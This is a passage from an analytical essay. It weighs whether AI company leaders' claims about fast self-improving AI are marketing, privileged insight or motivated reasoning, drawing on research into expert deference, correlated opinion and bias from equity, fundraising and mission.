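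Better evidence of marketing would be claims that grew before each sale of shares and faded afterwards. Anthropic's haven't faded so far. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that the most difficult safety work lay ahead and promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing new systems. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because the banks still had an option to buy up to 147 million more shares, worth $12.2 billion, and a listed company always has a reason to support its share price. OpenAI gave its model the "High" rating for self-improvement two months after Altman had put off the company's listing. Google and Meta, which had been public companies for years, joined in later that month. An approaching IPO can't explain those cases, though a more general wish to impress investors could.

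### Beliefs older than the products

Some founders expressed these beliefs before they had an AI product to sell. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while he was helping to set up OpenAI, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He wasn't yet selling AI, though he had some financial interest in exciting technology because he ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups.

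*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar argument about Elon Musk, whom critics had accused of warning about AI to increase sales. It replies that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him. But the donation would be good evidence of sincerity if it came before Musk had a commercial interest in AI, not merely before the accusation.

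These early statements are also limited evidence about the claims of 2026. Someone who feared superhuman AI in 2015 might still exaggerate how much a coding tool speeds up research today, or predict a date they don't believe in. Lovely found that Altman began to play down the risk of extinction as OpenAI grew, and said in November 2023 that he thought we were heading for "the best world ever". One reader of Lovely's article, commenting on an online forum, thought it looked as if Altman had used fear to get funding and then dropped it once optimism was more profitable. Lovely agreed that this was possible but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

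Lovely also tested the theory on the companies that had profited most from AI. If fear of AI served the interests of big technology companies, their leaders should have been spreading it. In late 2024 he found that Musk was the only one of their current leaders who explicitly said that AI could wipe out humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because Microsoft and Nvidia already had very profitable products, while start-ups have to convince investors of their future value.

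### What a motive shows

A commercial motive for making a claim makes the claim less informative, but it doesn't make it false. Drug companies have a strong motive to say that their drugs work, and some of those drugs do work. But if a company would predict rapid self-improvement whether or not it was coming, listeners can't learn from the prediction whether it is.

The same rule has to apply to people who reassure us. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, describes a 2014 meeting where Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to stop talking about the dangers of AI. LeCun, who worked for Zuckerberg, was there. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want politicians to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. He had a commercial motive to reassure people, as Huang does. If having a motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both Amodei's claim that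 AI is dangerous and Huang's claim that it is safe.

Critics often reach the marketing explanation because they have already decided that the claims are false. Barfield reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who holds that view would naturally ask why intelligent executives keep saying otherwise, and money is an obvious answer. But the executives could be mistaken, so the accusation of marketing needs separate evidence.

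Two assessments in the press lean toward sincerity. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, wrote in October 2025 that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He based this on his many years of judging corporate claims, and saw a real philosophical disagreement between them and Sacks about what AI is. The Economist was more tentative in its June 2026 article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, which the Hindustan Times republished. It granted that a market leader would naturally like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but judged that Anthropic's leaders "seem sincere" because they had worried about uncontrolled AI for years.

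Albergotti's judgement is hard to check because he doesn't say how often his instinct has been right. The Economist relies on a public record that anyone can check, and faking a worry for years before it became profitable would take unusual patience. Lovely also had some private evidence from an employee at a leading AI company, who said they had discussed extinction with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and that the concern was usually genuine. This is closer to what executives say when they have nobody to impress, but it comes from one unnamed insider and dates from about 2023.

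All three were judging whether people really fear AI, not whether they honestly report how fast it is improving itself. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics accept that the fear is real. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, agrees that the company's employees are genuinely worried, and thinks their worry makes it hypocritical to keep building AI.

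## The view that insiders have seen evidence outsiders have not

Insiders may be confident because they have seen more evidence, which is a simpler explanation than money or a taste for drama. In an interview for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former researcher at a leading AI company told Field, Douglas and Krueger that what mattered most was "having first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years ago. They also remember the objections critics raised then, which, in the researcher's words, "just turned out to be false". If this fully explains insiders' confidence, outsiders who dismiss their claims are ignoring the people with the best evidence.

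### What insiders can see

Staff use new models long before customers do. OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, Field and colleagues note, and Anthropic held Mythos back from the public.

Staff can also run a model on a much larger scale than outsiders can. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who does not work for an AI company, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that companies use their AIs with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary people. The number seems to loosely mean "vastly more", but the companies have a reason to keep computing power for themselves. The former researcher quoted above guessed that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million of AI researchers' salaries.

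The companies' research data are even harder for outsiders to see. These data include the scores of unreleased models, the computing power used for each training run and the staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR saw much of this at Anthropic for a report it published in November 2026, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

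Private data can change what a reasonable person concludes. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that argument, because the later models also improved faster than the old trend.

METR estimated in a report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and many readers concluded that self-improving AI was closer than they had thought. Mowshowitz was surprised that the report surprised anyone. He wrote that people who had seen the private evidence "were already shouting from the rooftops" that it was alarming, so outsiders should have expected it to look alarming. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI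 safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks that people who changed their minds a lot were right to do so, but had previously misjudged the evidence.

How much an insider's warning should change an outsider's mind depends on how closely such warnings follow the private data. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's private data show strong acceleration, and that the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if they did. If it would issue the same warning only 10% of the time without such data, the warning alone should raise the outsider's estimate to 90%, and an inspection that confirmed the acceleration would add little. But if the company would have issued the warning 60% of the time anyway, perhaps because its staff already expected acceleration, the estimate should rise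 only to 60%. In that case, the outsider could be surprised by the inspection without having reasoned badly, but should take the company's next warning more seriously.

### When access justifies deference

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended relying on experts even when you can't check their reasons. He argued that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who trusted people who knew more. But the layperson then has the expert's conclusion without the grounds for it, and Hardwig called this kind of trust blind.

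In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) thought that laypeople who lack a doctor's reasons for a diagnosis can still have reasons to believe the doctor has good ones. He listed five places to look for such reasons when experts disagree: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

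Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge insiders' arguments. Goldman distinguished statements that a layperson can't understand from statements that a layperson understands but can't check. Many claims about self-improving AI are of the second kind even for a computer science professor, who could understand Anthropic's research data but isn't allowed to see them. Goldman suggested that a layperson who can't judge the arguments could still watch who answers whose objections, though he warned that a polished debater can look better informed than they are. An AI executive who replies that the data are confidential may be telling the truth or dodging the question. Outsiders can learn more from how insiders answer objections that don't depend on secret data, such as the point that faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic conceded something close to this in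 its June essay.

Third-party opinions, including credentials from universities and employers, mostly show that insiders are good at building AI systems, not that they can predict when AI will build its own successor. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental-health professionals had much less expertise than their many credentials implied.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports on research funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 5% of those on research funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, so the difference doesn't prove that their researchers were wrong. But company-funded research usually reported good news, so readers learned less from good news than from bad. An AI company's admission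 that its tools help less than expected deserves extra weight for the same reason.

Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was harder to spot than one person's financial interest. Researchers who compete for funding may all get used to overstating their evidence, and then their agreement looks like confirmation. This could happen at an AI company or in a university department that has spent years arguing that the companies are wrong.

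### Why a thousand insiders are not a thousand witnesses

Thousands of well-informed employees can all be mistaken if they take their opinions from the same source. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing more from the followers' opinions, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

A colleague's agreement with the boss may add no evidence even if the colleague sometimes disagrees. If a company's head of research believes AI has doubled the pace of the work, and a colleague would agree 80% of the time whether or not that was true, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the colleague's agreement adds nothing. It counts as evidence only if the colleague is more likely to agree when the claim is true, for example because they ran their own experiment or looked for flaws in the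 boss's reasoning.

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. Let n people estimate the same quantity, such as a company's speed-up. Assume that their errors have the same variance, s² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the group's average is then

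s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m people with unrelated errors, it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000/500.5, or about two.

| People in the group | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
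| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A group's effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large the group is, so ten people with a correlation of 0.1 have a higher effective number than a thousand with a correlation of 0.5.

The 0.5 is only an illustration, but there is reason to expect a substantial correlation within a company, because colleagues see the same internal results and discuss them with each other. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they regularly talked about self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic should count for more than agreement within either, because each has its own models and data, though people who move between companies take their opinions with them. Sceptics' opinions are also less independent when they read the same critics and review each other's papers, so their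 agreement should count for less.

The formula measures only what agreement adds. One engineer who has seen the results of a training run may still know more about it than a hundred outsiders who have not.

### Knowing a model and predicting its successors

Someone can know exactly what today's best model does and still be bad at predicting what AI will do in 2028. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested the judgement of about 2,000 national security officials, who are also insiders of a kind. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. 96% of them would have done better if they had been less certain in every judgement. People with important jobs can badly overestimate how much they know, even when they have useful information.

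The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case against deferring to AI insiders. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor urged journalists and policymakers to stop relying on insiders' predictions about the future of technology. They estimated that private information put insiders at most a few months ahead, because several companies were close to the state of the art and some published their models. A few months matter little in a three-year forecast. They argued that universities had just as much technical expertise, and that extending a trend line took little of it. They also argued that insiders tended to neglect the business and social side of a forecast. Progress in self-driving cars, for example, depended partly on how far the public would tolerate experiments on its roads.

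Some insiders' forecasts seem to rest on public evidence. One company researcher told Field and colleagues about simply assuming, for planning, that the length of tasks AI could complete would keep doubling about every four months. That figure came from METR's published measurements, which any outsider could have used. Outsiders can also extrapolate from figures that companies publish. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who did this with Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads and found that the company could plausibly be near full automation of that research by the end of 2027.

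But the 2024 argument fits the claims made in 2026 less well. If models are now improving twice as fast, a lead of a few months is worth twice as much progress. A company that wants to automate its own research needs chips and money, but it doesn't have to wait for public acceptance. And a statement about how fast research is going at Anthropic today is a claim about the present, not a three-year forecast. Professional forecasters have given weight to private evidence on that question. Basu reported that the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, moved up the date when it expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers to 2027, largely because of METR's findings. Insiders' access is therefore a better reason to defer to them about what is happening now than about when AI will build its successor alone.

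Even about the present, the people closest to a technology are not always the most confident. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made this argument in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). His best-known example is the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how uncertain they were, while people who only used the figures were more confident. Opponents of the missiles were the least confident. One was Barry Goldwater, a 1964 US presidential candidate, who preferred bombers and complained that nobody had tested the missiles rigorously. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work starts high, dips in the middle and rises again, which is the trough in the title.

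People at an AI company can be at different points on MacKenzie's graph. The researcher who runs a survey of staff productivity knows how few people answered and how vague the questions were, while a chief executive or a sales manager may know only the final figure. All are insiders, but if MacKenzie's pattern holds, those who sound most certain may be relying on someone else's measurements. An outsider deciding whom to defer to would need to know who produced the figure.

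### The release test

Goldman considered track records perhaps the best evidence available to a layperson, and he explained how a layperson could check them. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. When he was writing, only someone with special knowledge could judge the prediction, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. If someone's predictions repeatedly turn out to be right, a layperson has good reason to believe that person has special knowledge.

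Private evidence about an AI model can be tested in the same way, because outsiders can check many claims about the model once the company releases it. You would record an insider's hint while the model was still secret, then see after the release whether independent users found what the insider had described. The hint would have to be specific and go beyond what anyone could have predicted from earlier models. You would also have to count the hints that were not borne out, which people tend to forget.

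Narayanan and colleagues describe how industry leaders gave assurances that models would keep improving for some years as companies made them larger and trained them on more data. In late 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling up models, then said that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". If the reports were right, the private evidence was worse than the public assurances implied, so outsiders can't always assume, as Mowshowitz did in 2026, that the two match.

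The failure was only partial, though. Narayanan and colleagues thought it was too early to rule out the approach, and they expected rapid gains from another method, giving a model more computing power to work on each answer. An insider who had promised only that models would keep improving would have been right.

Their other case concerns OpenAI insiders who hinted that the public would be more worried if it knew what they knew. When whistleblowers came forward, Narayanan and colleagues found that most of what they said about the models' dangers was the same kind of speculation that outsiders engaged in. The whistleblowers did reveal new facts about how OpenAI handled safety, but they apparently had little privileged evidence about the future of AI.

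Anthropic's estimate for Opus 5.5 held up better. Anthropic claimed a speedup of at least 1.5, and about six weeks later METR published a figure of about two, which supported the claim that research was speeding up. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, because METR attributed most, but not all, of the faster progress to AI. METR had to go inside the company to check, because a model's release doesn't show how quickly the company developed it.

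A few cases that people happen to remember can't establish how reliable insiders are. Narayanan and colleagues suggested systematically studying all the predictions that prominent insiders had made over the previous ten years. The former researcher who claimed that the critics' old objections had turned out to be false didn't list those objections, and such a study could also test that claim.

Companies can also make the test harder to apply. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could greatly speed up AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One PhD student thought companies would use a large model to produce cheaper ones and sell only those. Customers would then be testing a weaker model than the one insiders had talked about. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra with its "High" rating for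 self-improvement, so university researchers can now find out whether it is as useful to them as another capable engineer. If it isn't, OpenAI could still reply that its own staff have more computing power and better tools.

### What company and university researchers told interviewers

If private evidence explains insiders' confidence, researchers at AI companies should expect faster progress than equally qualified researchers elsewhere. Field and colleagues found roughly this pattern in interviews in August and September 2025. Of their 25 participants, seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were at universities. The rest came from other businesses and non-profits.

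Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements to existing methods. University researchers more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change and criticised the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement. Across all the groups, only two people clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

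Participants offered several explanations for the difference. Company researchers cited their experience of rapid progress, but some also said that "deep believers" tended to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical participants said that companies had an incentive to exaggerate because they depended on investors. A professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said that people who raised the subject risked being treated as crackpots. Company researchers would be more confident than university researchers under any of these explanations, so the difference between the groups can't show which of them is right.

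The sample is also small and unusual. The interviewers invited 182 people and 25 agreed, probably including a disproportionate number who were already interested in the subject. Ten came through personal recommendations or the interviewers' professional contacts. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted participants' positions for the charts that compare the groups.

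Two smaller findings also bear on whether access to private evidence produces confidence. Participants familiar with Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, and a Chinese professor described the country's AI companies as focused on applications and making money. If these accounts are accurate, working on advanced AI doesn't by itself make people expect self-improvement. But they were second-hand impressions, and Chinese companies may have had less powerful models. The four former employees of leading companies had also seen private evidence, but no longer worked where colleagues and managers encouraged talk of self-improvement, and they had mixed views on how clear the path to it was. That would be surprising if access alone produced confidence, but there were only four of them, what they had seen was out of date, and researchers with doubts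 may have been more likely to leave.

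## How equity, funding and mission can bend sincere belief

AI company employees differ from outsiders in their motives as well as their private evidence. Many own shares in their employer, depend on its next round of funding and think their work matters for the future of humanity. Each of these gives them a reason to want certain claims about self-improving AI to be true. This can bias their beliefs through motivated reasoning, in which people, usually without noticing, weigh evidence so as to reach a conclusion they have reason to want.

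### From a wish to a belief

Psychologists long disagreed about whether wishes affect beliefs. A student who blames bad luck for a failed exam may be protecting their pride, or may have good reason to call it a fluke because they passed every earlier exam. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that wishes do affect beliefs, within limits. People who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed.

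People's wishes can affect which evidence they look for, both in their memories and in new information. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people who had been led to think introversion was desirable were quicker to remember times when they had behaved like introverts. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that participants who expected to have to persuade others overestimated how well they had performed. When these participants could gather information about their performance, they searched in a way that brought them more good news.

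People also examine unwelcome evidence more critically. Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as minor. In another experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether it deterred crime. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study it disagreed with, such as a sample that was too small. But the first study they read had swayed both sides until the experimenters gave them a list of possible criticisms. People seem to accept unwelcome evidence when they can't find a respectable objection to it.

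A wish can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski thought that people who want a particular answer stop, or "freeze", their inquiry when they reach it. Kunda agreed that this could happen but thought that wishes also changed which facts and rules people used before they stopped.

Stopping tests once a result looks right can inflate the result even when every measurement is honest. For example, AI might make a team 1.5 times as fast, with each test of the speed-up equally likely to give 1.2 or 1.8. The team accepts 1.8, but 1.2 looks wrong, so it repeats the test and keeps the second result. It will end up with 1.8 three-quarters of the time and 1.2 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.65, which is 10% too high. A sceptical team that repeated only the high results would get an average of 1.35.

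The need for a plausible case limits how far people can fool themselves. In the research on introversion, extraverts who had been led to admire introverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than introverts did. Vague questions leave more room for self-deception. Kunda cites a finding that people are more likely to think they are above average on traits that are open to interpretation, and that this tendency shrinks when they have to use a specific definition. "How much faster is our research?" is a vague question, because the answer depends on what counts as research and what the same work would have taken without AI.

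### Three experiments with randomly assigned interests

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same information. They predicted how much a judge who had read the file had awarded, then tried to agree on a settlement.

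When participants learned their side before they read the file, the motorcyclist's side predicted an award about $18,600 higher than the driver's side did. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. Of the pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Most of the bias therefore seems to arise while people read the evidence, and it is hard to undo afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Stark and Milyavsky summarise earlier research which found that lawyers are also prone to the bias, so legal training doesn't seem to remove it.

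The second experiment is closer to the position of a founder about to meet investors. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, had 288 people take an intelligence test and then privately estimate how likely they were to be in the top two of a group of four. Before giving this estimate, half of them learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, in short face-to-face interviews, that they had done well. Everyone could also earn money by stating their real belief in the private estimate.

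The people who expected to persuade someone gave an average probability of 62.0%, and the others gave 57.8%. Half of all participants must be in the top two, so the right average was 50% and both groups were overconfident. The prospect of an interview increased the overconfidence by about half. The difference stopped being statistically significant when the researchers left out one unusually pessimistic person, but they found a slightly larger one, 60.8% against 54.4%, when they repeated the experiment with 400 new people.

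Confidence also made participants more convincing. Before the interviews, the researchers gave participants a clue about their performance that was wrong a quarter of the time, which made some people more confident than others by chance. Each percentage point of extra confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about a third of a point. A sincere believer may therefore raise more money than a sceptic with the same data, even if both are honest.

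Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied the question outside the laboratory, with 473 experienced debaters from 58 countries. The debaters were competing at four international competitions, where the organisers decide at random who argues for a motion and who against. They had 15 minutes to prepare and, just before speaking, answered questions about facts related to the motion, how often their side would win in the other rooms, and how to divide money between charities.

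The debaters' beliefs changed within fifteen minutes. They were more likely to think a factual statement was true if it helped their side, and they became more confident that their side had the better case. On both measures, the two sides were about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. If the answers followed a bell curve, a typical debater on one side would favor that side more than about 60% of the opposing debaters. The effect on donations was weak. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the average effect in earlier laboratory studies was about five times as large, perhaps because those studies chose more divisive topics or because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

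The bias was hard to remove. After debaters heard the other side's arguments for an hour, they could list more of them, but their bias was about the same size. Raising the reward for accurate answers from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, but just as biased about the strength of their case. The competitions' expert judges predicted the bias, so it persisted even though the debating community knew about it.

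Random assignment ensures that people didn't choose the side they already believed in. It puts about as many natural optimists on one side as on the other, so a consistent difference between the sides must come from the assignment. Without random assignment, the cause is unclear. For example, Kunda mentions that smokers were less convinced than non-smokers by an official report on the dangers of smoking, but the smokers may have started because they already thought smoking was fairly safe.

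AI company staff are like the smokers in that nobody assigned them to their group at random. In a clean test, a company would give shares to a random half of its new recruits and ask everyone a year later when they expect AI to build its own successor. No company is known to have done this. The experiments show that interests can change sincere beliefs, but not how much they have changed beliefs at OpenAI or Anthropic. Even in the lawsuit, the gap between the two sides doesn't show which of them was further from the judge's award.

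### How denial spreads between colleagues

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou explains why colleagues sometimes worsen each other's wishful thinking instead of correcting it. In his model, everyone in a group works on a shared project and receives the same good or bad news about it. Each person can accept bad news or find a way to ignore it. Ignoring it lets them keep looking forward to success, but they also keep putting effort into a project that may not be worth it.

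A member's eventual payoff, before subtracting the cost of their own effort, is

θ × (α × own effort + (1 − α) × colleagues' average effort)

Here θ is the value of the project, and 1 − α is the share of the payoff that depends on colleagues. The effect of their denial on you depends on whether θ is positive or negative after bad news. If θ is positive, the project is disappointing but still worth doing, so colleagues who ignore the news and keep working make you better off. That makes the news less painful to accept, so their denial tends to make yours less likely. If θ is negative, colleagues who keep working do damage. The more of them are in denial, the worse the future you would have to face if you were realistic, and the more tempting it is to join them. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

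When people depend on each other enough, two groups with the same information can settle into opposite beliefs. Write θH for the project's value after good news, θL for its value after bad news and q for the probability of good news. Realism and collective denial can then both be stable, for some strengths of the desire to look forward to success, if

(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL)

For example, if good news has a probability of 80% and the project is worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad news, the left side is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the right side is 1 − α. Both outcomes become possible once more than 40% of each person's payoff depends on colleagues. Managers' mistakes also affect their staff more than the reverse, so leaders' realism or denial spreads down the hierarchy.

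Bénabou's examples come from companies that collapsed. Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company shares, and most never moved the money, though they could have at nearly any point. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30% of the shares until the last day. They lost their savings along with their jobs, which suggests that many believed in the company. But people examined these cases because they ended badly, and companies where staff kept their shares and grew rich don't appear in studies of delusion. Bénabou noted that nobody had yet done a formal study of motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market.

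An AI company resembles Bénabou's high-risk case in some ways. Its technology is new, the possible gains and losses are enormous, and a large part of an employee's wealth may depend on decisions made by others. But Bénabou expects denial to be strongest where people have few ways out, and a good AI researcher can easily find another job. Staff who are free to sell their shares can also make their wealth depend less on their colleagues' decisions.

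It is also unclear what the bad news would be. If progress had stalled, colleagues who kept ordering chips would be wasting shareholders' money, and the model would predict contagious optimism about self-improvement. If the bad news were instead that AI was becoming impossible to control, colleagues who pressed on would be endangering everyone, and the model would predict contagious denial of the danger. But many AI researchers have spoken openly about the danger, which is hard to explain as taking refuge from an unpleasant future. In September 2026, the Romanian news site Digi24, relaying a Business Insider article, reported that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

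### What shares reward

Shares give employees a reason to hope for rapid progress, but only if it turns out well. Imagine an engineer whose shares will be worth $5 million if AI soon automates AI research and stays under control, $1 million if progress is slow, and nothing if rapid progress ends in disaster or a government ban. She puts the chance of rapid progress at 40% and thinks that it would end badly one time in ten. On average her shares are worth

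0.4 × 0.9 × $5 million + 0.6 × $1 million = $2.4 million

The figure would rise to $3.1 million if she raised her estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 60%, and fall to $1.6 million if she instead thought rapid progress had a 50% chance of ending badly. Her most comfortable belief is that self-improving AI is close and her company can handle it. Rapid progress would be worth less to her than slow progress only if she thought the chance of a bad ending was above 80%.

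Bénabou cites an experiment close to this situation, in which the economist Guy Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high or low price. A shareholder, like a seller, gains from a high price, but a company's future depends on more facts than a laboratory price does, and an employee knows many of them.

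Selling some shares reduces this interest, but an employee who has sold may still be due more. Promising shares to charity reduces it less than one might expect, because someone who has pledged most of their fortune to a cause they care about can do more good if the price rises, and may find it easier to wish for a high price on behalf of a charity than for themselves. The pledge is evidence that the person isn't mainly after luxury, but it doesn't make them neutral about the company's prospects.

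Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, holds roughly the beliefs that suit his financial interest. According to Digi24, he dismissed researchers' fears of catastrophe as nonsense. Researchers who hold shares have a similar interest but say the danger is real, so money can't be the only influence on their beliefs about it. Money could still be leading them to overestimate how fast AI will improve.

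### What raising money rewards

Executives who ask investors for money have to present the same optimistic forecast again and again. If 15 minutes of preparation can change a debater's opinion, months of meetings with investors could change an executive's. Unlike a debater, the executive may also receive billions of dollars, which would seem to confirm the forecast even if the investors relied mainly on the executive's own confidence.

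The pressure to raise money can also affect people who never meet an investor. A research team that wants more computing power has to argue for it inside the company, and "this will speed up all our other research" is a good argument for almost any project.

Investors reward companies for forecasting that AI will make research cheaper, but they might withdraw their money if a company forecast that nobody would be able to supervise that research. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September 2026 that the company's largest models could now train smaller ones, which saved some of the enormous cost of training. Digi24 presented this as an example of recursive self-improvement that Wall Street would see as a business opportunity and some researchers would find terrifying.

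### What a sense of mission rewards

Many people work at AI companies because they think powerful AI is dangerous and want careful people to build it. Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. According to Digi24, he wrote in September 2026 that developers carried on despite the risk partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believed they were racing less responsible developers, who would misuse the technology or build it less safely.

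Marks was explaining why companies build AI, and he didn't say that these pressures had distorted anyone's forecasts. But in his explanation, a safety-minded employee's justification depends heavily on beliefs about the future. For the justification to hold, powerful AI has to be coming soon, or there would be time to do the safety research elsewhere. Others have to be about to build it anyway, or staying out of the race would be safer. And it has to be dangerous enough to need careful developers, but not so dangerous that they can't control it.

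An employee who gave up any of these beliefs might have to reconsider years of work, which is a strong motive to scrutinize opposing evidence more harshly than supporting evidence. An employee who joined a frontier lab because time seemed short would lose the main excuse for helping to speed up AI development if self-improving AI turned out to be 30 years away. In a debate that Albergotti reported, the YouTuber and AI safety researcher Rob Miles said Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. His opponent, Liron Shapira, accused the company of "tractability washing", meaning that its work makes the problem look solvable and so makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. If Shapira is right, the belief that AI can be controlled is the one most likely to be inflated.

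According to Business Insider, as relayed by Digi24, a mission also helps AI companies recruit. On this account, AI researchers usually come from universities and want to do good, so offering to make them rich isn't enough. A company can instead tell them that the technology is so dangerous that they must help make it safe, which also eases their guilt about the money. This is a journalist's theory about other people's motives, and a researcher who had concluded that AI was dangerous would behave the same way. But it does show how the incentives can combine, because researchers can use the same mission to justify both taking the job and keeping their shares.

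Equity, funding and mission all give people at AI companies a reason to believe that progress will be fast. Their effects on beliefs about danger differ, because the mission depends on the danger being serious, while shareholders and investors would prefer it to be small. Motivated reasoning could therefore more easily explain why someone at an AI company expects self-improvement soon than why the same person expects it to kill people.

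### Critics have interests too

A critic can be just as attached to a belief as an AI researcher is. Someone who has said for ten years that language models are a dead end has a reputation that depends on being right, and perhaps subscribers who want to hear the same view again. A professor whose own methods lost out to language models might also be glad to hear that progress had stalled. Albergotti called the claim that Anthropic's safety talk is a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for people in the White House who want faster AI development and for some of Anthropic's competitors.

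Another experiment in Kunda's review shows how this could affect how critics judge AI. Participants watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Compared with those who expected him as a partner, those who expected to play against him rated his knowledge lower, attributed more of his score to luck and gave higher estimates of how well the average student would do. When an AI model does well in a test, a critic can likewise say that the test was easy or that the model had seen the answers. Such objections are sometimes correct, and readers can tell whether they are motivated by checking whether the critic also raises them when a model does badly.

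Critics face different penalties for being wrong, though. A critic who underestimates AI may lose readers and some professional standing, but probably won't lose a fortune. But a critic usually has no colleagues with access to internal data who could correct the mistake. Debaters on both sides of a motion came to believe their own arguments, so anyone who argues publicly about AI for a living should expect some of the same effect.

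### What this explanation predicts

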